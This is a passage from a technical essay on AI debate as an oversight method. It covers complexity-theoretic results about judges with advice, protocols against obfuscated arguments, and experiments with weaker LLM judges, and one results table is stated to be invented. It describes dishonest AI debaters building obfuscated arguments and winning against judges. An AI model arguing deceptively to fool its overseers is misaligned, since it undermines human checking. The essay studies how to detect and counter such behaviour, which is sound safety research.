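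where O(log n) means at most c log n for some constant c. The proof that debaters can reduce every problem in PSPACE/poly to so few queries starts from the older result about PSPACE.

1. Suppose that a program with polynomial memory solves the problem with advice a_n. If m bits describe its state, it must stop within 2^m steps or run forever.
2. The debater who argues for "yes" writes down the program's state halfway through the run. The other debater picks the half to dispute. After m rounds of this, they disagree about a single step.
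3. A polynomial-time judge who has a_n can check that step. If the program consults its advice there, the judge looks up the same bit in its own copy.
4. This judge is equivalent to a circuit of polynomial size with a_n built into its wiring. Instead of running the circuit, the judge lets Alice write down the value of every gate and lets Bob name one. It then reads only O(log n) bits.

The converse starts with a judge who reads at most c log n bits and shows that polynomial advice is enough to describe it.

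1. Over all its runs, this judge can reach fewer than n^c positions. We can delete every round in which it never reads either debater's message. An honest debater simply imagines that the opponent wrote 0 in the missing round and continues from there. The transcript that remains has polynomial length.
2. We can write the judge as a lookup table. For each sequence of bits that the judge might have read so far, the table gives the next position to read, and for each complete sequence it gives the verdict. The table has polynomially many rows.
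3. Let a_n be this table. A single polynomial-time program can follow any such table, whatever n is.
4. A program with polynomial memory and the same table can play out every possible debate, one after another, and work out who wins with perfect play. The problem is therefore in PSPACE/poly.

The advice is the judge's set of instructions. For the judge who read five bits about the 16 drugs, the table has 31 rows that name a position and 32 that give a verdict. The judge uses 15 of the position rows only to read the next choice in the debate. The other 16 name the drug at the end of each path and record which drugs form the dangerous pairs. If two drugs from different pairs were swapped in the table, the judge would approve some dangerous prescriptions even with perfect debaters.

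Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the human effort debate requires grows with log n and not with the difficulty of the task. This is true of how much the judge reads, but in cross-examination the judge also has to know the type of the gate that Bob names and where its inputs come from. For a circuit of a million gates with no regular pattern, a list of this wiring takes roughly 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, although the judge consults only one line of it in each debate. If the wiring follows a simple rule, a short program can compute that line instead. The judge reads 23 bits and DQC is the same in both cases, even though the first requires a large reference list and the second requires almost none.

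### What debate leaves unchanged

Debaters raise what a polynomial-time judge can decide from P to PSPACE, or from P/poly to PSPACE/poly if the judge has advice. The advice is limited to polynomial length both with and without debaters.

Working alone, the pharmacist with the table of dangerous pairs among 2,000 drugs looks up all 190 pairs of the patient's twenty medicines. With debaters, Bob names the worst pair, and the pharmacist looks up only that one. If any combination could be harmful, and the pharmacist had a quick test for each, Bob could name one of the million combinations and save twelve days of testing. A single untrusted AI could also point out a danger, but only Bob's silence is evidence of safety, because he wins by finding a danger. Debate therefore solves the second pharmacist's problem, provided that Bob can find the dangerous combination. But the first pharmacist still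 needs the whole table of pairs, which is 1,999,000 bits long.

The counting limit on a judge working alone also applies when debaters are added. Once we fix the judge's program and advice, perfect play determines who wins on each question, so each advice string produces exactly one truth table, however long the debate. Raz's protocol escapes this limit because the prover cannot see the judge's random advice. Here the debaters know the judge's advice, which they need to play perfectly.

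A counting argument also limits how much debate can reduce the judge's reading. There are 2^1,048,576 truth tables for 20-bit questions, but a judge who reads at most 15 bits has fewer than 2^557,100 possible lookup tables, once we remove the rounds it never reads. For nearly every truth table, the judge must therefore read at least 16 bits. Without debate, it could read all 20 bits of the question and look up the answer, so debate lets it read at most four fewer. Its lookup table would also have to be about as long as the truth table. Debate greatly reduces the judge's reading only for problems with enough structure for a short string to capture.

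Debate therefore helps the first pharmacist no more than rival handbooks did, because the pharmacist's program and advice give no reason to believe Bob's claim about the side effect over Alice's denial.

The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination alone doesn't require this, since Alice and Bob can each evaluate a circuit of s gates in about s steps and compare the results. But a debater who has to write down the halfway state of a run of 2^1,000 steps must in general know the outcome of such a run.

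The other strong assumption is that both debaters and the judge know f. Nobody has a circuit that decides whether a prescription is safe, and operators who had a small one could run it themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading logarithmically many bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is an opaque system such as a large language model, or when the judge has to query an oracle for human values.

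### When the human is a black box

Most recent work on debate represents human judgement as an oracle instead of writing down the judge's knowledge. Irving notes that these models assume the full computation, including every human answer, would give a safe result. The debaters' task is to make that computation unnecessary, which makes limited computing power a serious obstacle.

*Obfuscated arguments* are the standard example of this obstacle. Suppose that x is the product of two huge secret primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to win, he has to choose an interval that contains a factor, which would require factoring x. Alice can make this argument without knowing the factors herself.

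*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with this by having Bob estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of looking for the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim, states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward proportional to his error. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 1/q.

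The protocol accepts a correct argument only if it is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. An honest Alice loses if she has no stable argument available. Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with only moderately more computing power than she has, provided each claim has few subclaims. His work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim, and this factor is already about a billion when q is 10. His strategy also has to be fitted to Alice's.

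*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to changes in these answers. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and Alice splits that one in the same way. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Alice's current claim is false and Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches the lie with probability at least ρ^(−d).

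Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of 99 studies support it, and whether each study supports it depends on 99 further claims, for three levels in all. If the claim is false and Alice says that 66 studies support it, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false.

| Subclaims that Alice says support her, out of 99 | False ones if she is wrong | ρ | Chance of catching her over three levels |
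|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | At least 50 | 1.98 | 1 in 8 |
| 66 | At least 17 | 3.88 | 1 in 59 |
| 60 | At least 11 | 5.45 | 1 in 162 |
| 50 | At least 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

With 66 supporters at each level, about 270 runs catch a false claim with probability 99%, and each run takes one human judgement. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements. Repetition doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because she wins every run. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each individual question, and Bob's strategy works against every Alice. But if a claim depends on all q of its subclaims, as in a chain of proof steps, ρ is q, and the method is no better than checking everything.

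Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while the human remains a black box. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, the judge and an honest Bob together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d queries to the human to be right with probability 1 − δ. For the claim that none of 190 pairs of drugs is dangerous, with one level and δ = 0.1, the bound is 152 queries. With fewer queries, there is always some set of human answers that we could change to reverse the correct conclusion, and Bob and the judge would probably not notice because they are unlikely to query that set.

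This does not conflict with the theorem about O(log n) bits, because the bound limits the work of finding a flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would need only one query here, but the debaters would first have to go through all q^d claims at the bottom.

*How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two debaters with a single prover. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this cannot work for every computation with an oracle, since a computation may depend on all of the oracle's answers. It therefore requires that the result still hold if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The prover commits to all the questions and answers by sending a hash, and proves that they lead to the claimed result. The judge then checks 2/ε of the answers, chosen at random, by asking the human. For ε = 0.001, that takes 2,000 human judgements, whether the full computation uses a million judgements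 or a billion. If more than 0.1% of the committed answers are wrong, the sample misses them all with probability at most 14%. The protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

A second protocol in the paper needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that can be evaluated at points with no ordinary meaning, like the extra points in Raz's protocol. A database can be extended to such points by calculation, but a pharmacist can't say how toxic a compound would be if its third feature had a meaningless value such as 7.

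### Could advice open the box?

The lower bound applies only to black boxes, so a judge whose knowledge is written down as advice might escape it. None of these papers proves a protocol or a limit for that case, so the question is open. Li and colleagues point out that proof systems become much stronger when the parties can see how the judge works, as the theorem IP = PSPACE shows. They think it implausible that such methods could be adapted to people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement.

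If the human's answers came from a known program with a known advice string, Bob and the judge could compute them, and a bound on queries would be meaningless. But this would not necessarily reduce the debaters' work. For example, the claim about the factors of x involves no human judgement, yet Bob still has no efficient way to find the false interval. Miller–Rabin settles that question by a different method, but nobody knows a general way to find such methods. Escaping the bound therefore requires both the written knowledge and a protocol that uses it.

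More realistically, the human's knowledge is known to fit into a short string, but nobody has the string. Whether this helps depends on the kind of string. Suppose the human's judgements about the registry follow a rule with at most 500 exceptions, the rule calls a group of 190 compounds safe, and Alice claims they are all safe. If the list has fewer than 500 exceptions, one more could make any one of these compounds toxic, and the result would still be an allowed string. The argument behind the lower bound still works, so Bob and the judge again need at least 152 queries to be right 90% of the time.

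Suppose instead that a compound is toxic exactly when it has two particular features out of the 20, and that only the choice of features is unknown. There are 190 possible rules, and ten well-chosen queries identify the right one. Five find the later of the two features by asking about compounds that have only the first k features, for different values of k, and five more find the earlier one. After that, Bob and the judge can answer every question about the registry themselves. The bound fails here because no allowed change affects only a few compounds. Low-degree polynomials have the same property. Limiting the length of the advice is therefore not enough to avoid the bound. It must also be impossible to change the human's answers in a few places without changing them in many. Expertise that consists largely of separate facts about separate drugs does not meet this second condition.

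When the judge is an AI model, its operators do have its code, in the form of its weights. They could treat the weights as advice and compute the model's verdicts directly, without querying an oracle. Any guarantee would then apply to this model's verdict, which might differ from a human judge's.

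## Testing the model on judges whose knowledge is varied

The theorems about advice leave open whether a real judge's mistakes come from missing facts, too little reasoning or something else. We can test this by varying what a judge receives before the question and, separately, how much reasoning it may do. If the formal model describes real judges well, more facts should fix some mistakes, more reasoning should fix others, and some should need both. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to vary exactly these two things, but several come close to varying one of them.

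### A two-by-two design

Suppose we invent 200 drugs and choose at random which four of twelve enzymes each one blocks. A handbook of about 1,800 bits records the choices. The judge is a language model, which cannot have learned the entries in training, because the drugs don't exist, or work them out, because they are random. We write the handbook before choosing any questions and use the same one for all of them, so it counts as advice.

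We either give the judge the handbook or withhold it, and we let it write either 50 or 50,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. In each of the four conditions, the judge answers 400 yes-or-no questions of each of these kinds, and we choose the questions so that half of the correct answers are yes:

- Fact: does this drug block the seventh enzyme?
- Search: do any three of these twenty drugs together block all twelve enzymes? The question states what each drug blocks, and there are 1,140 trios to consider.
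- Combined: the same as a search question, except that only the handbook states what each drug blocks.

The following results are invented.

| Kind of question | Neither | Handbook only | Long reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 50% | 98% | 51% | 98% |
| Search | 58% | 57% | 93% | 94% |
| Combined | 49% | 57% | 51% | 90% |

Results like these would support the model. The handbook alone is enough for the fact questions, just as one sentence from a colleague would have helped the first pharmacist. Reasoning alone is enough for the search questions, just as more time would have helped the second pharmacist. On the combined questions, the handbook alone adds 8 points and reasoning alone adds 2, but together they add 41, which is 31 more than the sum of their separate gains. With 400 questions in each cell, the standard error of that 31-point difference is about 5.

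Other patterns would count against the model. If the handbook and the longer reasoning each raised accuracy in all three rows by similar amounts, knowing which one a judge lacked would not help us choose a remedy. We could also repeat the test with real drugs. If reasoning alone then raised accuracy on the fact questions to 80%, the judge would be deriving some entries from chemistry it already knows or recalling them from training, so for that judge the handbook would partly store the results of computation.

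A control handbook with the entries shuffled among the drugs would show whether the judge uses the contents or merely reacts to a longer prompt. We should vary the reasoning allowance of a single model instead of comparing a small model with a large one, since larger models usually know more and reason better. Repeating the test with 2,000 and 20,000 drugs would show how the judge's performance changes as the handbook grows.

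### From hidden articles to weaker judges

Early experiments on debate between language models mostly put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text from it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) kept three such tasks and added six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The judge's only disadvantage in the new tasks was that it was usually a weaker model. They used 128 questions from each task.

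When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did best when they simply read the article themselves. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better by answering alone. (Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the model that played the debaters, so it had no disadvantage to overcome.)

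Neither comparison isolates the effect of advice. The hidden article was part of the question, because its contents determined the right answer to that particular case. The debaters could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real, so they were pointing the judge to trusted parts of the question. In the other tasks, the models differed in both knowledge and reasoning ability.

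Kenton and colleagues also asked some judges to reason step by step before answering, which comes closer to varying computing time. This either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that the weaker judges disregarded better arguments from the debaters because of their own reasoning. The result is weak evidence about computing time, because the judges were built before developers began training models to reason at length.

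### Source documents

The published study closest to the two-by-two design is *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) of the company Hosho. Three judges of differing capability assessed the same 1,100 claims, with and without the document that each claim was supposed to respect. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it accepts. Without the document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing would give 0.5. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The document therefore raised scores by about 0.2. The choice of judge changed them by only about 0.02, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

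A second test gave some sign of the pattern in the combined row. The judges had to find the passages that human annotators had marked as errors in AI-written answers. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false complaints, ranged from 0.185 to 0.217 without the sources and from 0.336 to 0.476 with them. The scores thus differed more between judges when they had the sources, as we would expect if the task needs both facts and skill. But three judges are too few to establish this.

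The source helped the judge little on summaries of long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use a source that long. They also gave the judge a source that belonged to a different answer. The judge then found 76% of the errors instead of 61%, but its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so counting only the errors found would make an irrelevant source look helpful. With the right source, the judge found 92% of the errors and made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer.

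Each of these documents belongs to a particular case, so they are not advice either. The closest thing to advice in the study was a fixed list of 25 kinds of requirement, which Kumar and colleagues tested on a task about following instructions. The list raised the share of violations the judge found by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 19 points. Kumar and colleagues did not vary reasoning time. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance.

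### Reference answers and marking guides

Many developers give an AI judge a reference answer to compare with the answer under review. Formally, a reference is part of the question if it comes with one case, but it can be advice if the same reference has to serve many cases. For example, a solution that an examiner writes once and uses to mark 200 exam scripts is advice.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five AI markers on 1,151 physics questions from schools and textbooks. The markers saw either no solution, the official solution or a false one. The official solutions improved the accuracy of their marks and the false ones reduced it, so the markers were relying on the solution they were given instead of checking the physics themselves. Each solution accompanied only one answer, which makes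 it more like part of the question than advice.

The essays in the same study provide a better test of advice, because the AI markers received general guidance that applied to every essay. On 55 scripts of five essays each, this guidance did not help the markers agree with people about which scripts were better. Adding marked example essays brought the average AI mark close to the average human mark, but agreement on ranking stayed near zero. The examples seem to have changed how strict the markers were without helping them tell good essays from bad ones. The human marks were also an imperfect standard, which limits what the comparison can show about the quality of the AI marking.

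Judges do not always follow a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 AI judges whether other answers matched the wrong references. The judges only had to compare two texts, yet on one set of science questions, replacing the references with randomly chosen ones reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 96% to 36%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference conflicted with its background knowledge.

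Lee and colleagues also tested two versions of the same model, one of which reasons at length before answering. Their results on the same science questions form a two-by-two table.

| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% |

The version that reasons lost 14 points and the other lost 49, so reasoning seems to help a judge follow reference material it disbelieves. But the two versions also differ in training, and just telling judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The experiment measures whether a judge follows a text, not whether the text supplies something the judge lacked.

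The markers in the physics study trusted false solutions, whereas the judges in Lee and colleagues' study overruled false references, perhaps because a model is surer of a well-known fact than of a physics solution. Lee and colleagues found some support for this, as their judges overruled references more often when the wrong answer was a famous name. When the wrong reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy barely fell.

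In the formal model, the program M uses its advice correctly by construction. An experimenter can put a handbook in a language model's prompt but cannot be sure that the model will follow it, especially if it learned something different in training. This is the main reason to use invented drugs in the two-by-two design.

A correct reference can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the news article behind each summary, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. When they added a correct summary by a human writer, the judge's score fell to 0.618 because it began to reject true sentences that the human writer had left out. But on questions with a single right answer, the judge scored higher with a reference answer (0.919) than with the source material (0.852). *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adds that averaging over several judges does not help if they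 all reject the same correct answers because the references omit them.

### Judges who start with a false belief

A false belief that a judge holds before seeing the question resembles false advice. Carro and colleagues' experiment used ten little-known topics in science and technology, with ten specific disputes about each. For example, a judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably give wrong answers about how the United States regulated them. Because one general belief affects ten questions, it is closer to advice than a document that comes with a single question is.

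The experiment put a true or false general belief in the prompts of several AI judges. Each judge then chose between two specific claims before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Belief in the prompt | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% | 5.6% |
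| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate when its prompt contained neither belief. A false belief was much worse than none, and debate did little to correct it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why debate helped AI judges more in the experiments with hidden texts.

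These results are hard to interpret, though, because the prompts included instructions for each judge to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept giving wrong answers may have been correctly following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main comparison, while consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, left it about the same. The study had 507 participants across five conditions. The researchers recorded participants' existing general beliefs rather than assigning beliefs at random, so people with true beliefs may have differed from people with false ones in other ways too.

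In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges with stronger convictions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. Over 448 sessions, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions, a single AI consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

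The results don't fit well with treating the sceptics as judges with false advice. Before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the others 64.2%, and both groups gained about 7 points. If the sceptics' general beliefs had worked like a wrong a_n for these questions, the sceptics should have started much further behind. The claims were often too specific for a general attitude to settle, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

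The consultant's argument resembles an NP witness, but the judges were poor at checking it. An NP verifier would never accept a witness for a false claim. When a judge was right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, however, the judge switched in 51% of 140 sessions, compared with 75% of 83 sessions when the judge was wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that matched the human participants, including their ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o was right after 77.3% of debates with a persona, even when the debaters did not know the persona, and 69.8% without one. A persona contains almost no information about the specific claims, so it probably changed how the judge weighed the arguments. In the formal model's terms, text in a prompt can change the program as well as the advice, and an experimenter cannot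 easily tell which changed.

### A critic when nothing is hidden

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that had the whole question but were weaker than the models they judged. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

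The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. It raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by between 14 and 16 points, although one of these gains shrank to 7 with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, it made no significant difference. Two things distinguished the successful pairs:

- The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
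- The judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which a critic helped the judge reach the right verdict. The problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected s only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible, because the total must be at least 5, the judge confirmed this and rejected the program.

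In an unsuccessful case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge replied that the program handled n = 0 separately, but it contained no such code.

The critic's objection is a good example of a witness. But the definition of NP assumes a verifier that always runs the check, and some of these judges only summarised the objection. Before relying on a theorem about witnesses, an operator could measure how often the judge checks them.

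The study cannot show what the weaker judges lacked. A judge that accepts the tree program may not have searched long enough for a counterexample, or may not know the formula 2n − 1. Elasky and colleagues partly controlled for computing time by adding a second model to defend solutions, which did not bring the same benefit as a critic. But this extra computation went into the arguments, not the judge's own reasoning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the judge a list of such formulas in one condition and more reasoning tokens in another.

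### A limited number of checks

One small experiment from 2026 varied both the judge's ability and its access to facts. It used three fictional continents, each with a page of invented history and politics, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had the page for the relevant continent and debated each question three times. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge did not have the page, but it could check whether the text supported specific claims from the debate by querying another model that had it. This table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

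| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Surprisingly, two checks made both judges worse, raising the dishonest debater's success rate by 7.5 points for each judge. The more capable judge showed no sign of coping better. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, and could have occurred even if the dishonest debater's true success rate were as high as 7%.

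An oracle model answered the checks, and some of its answers were wrong. In one debate, the larger judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have answered that the text didn't address this, but it answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. Errors like this caused about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge went wrong only after using checks. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

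In the formal model, access to an oracle can't make the best program for a task perform worse, because the program can ignore the oracle. Theorems about what a class of judges can solve concern the best program in that class, but an experiment measures a particular judge, which may use extra information badly. The results therefore don't contradict any theorem, but they are a reason not to assume that a real judge will benefit from every resource that would help an ideal one.

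The fictional continents would also suit the two-by-two design. Each page covers about 35 questions, so a judge who received it before the first question would have advice in the formal sense. The experimenter could then vary how long the judge may reason. It would be best to leave out the debaters at first. With their help, the larger judge gave the right answer in 98% of debates without seeing the page, so advice could hardly improve its score.
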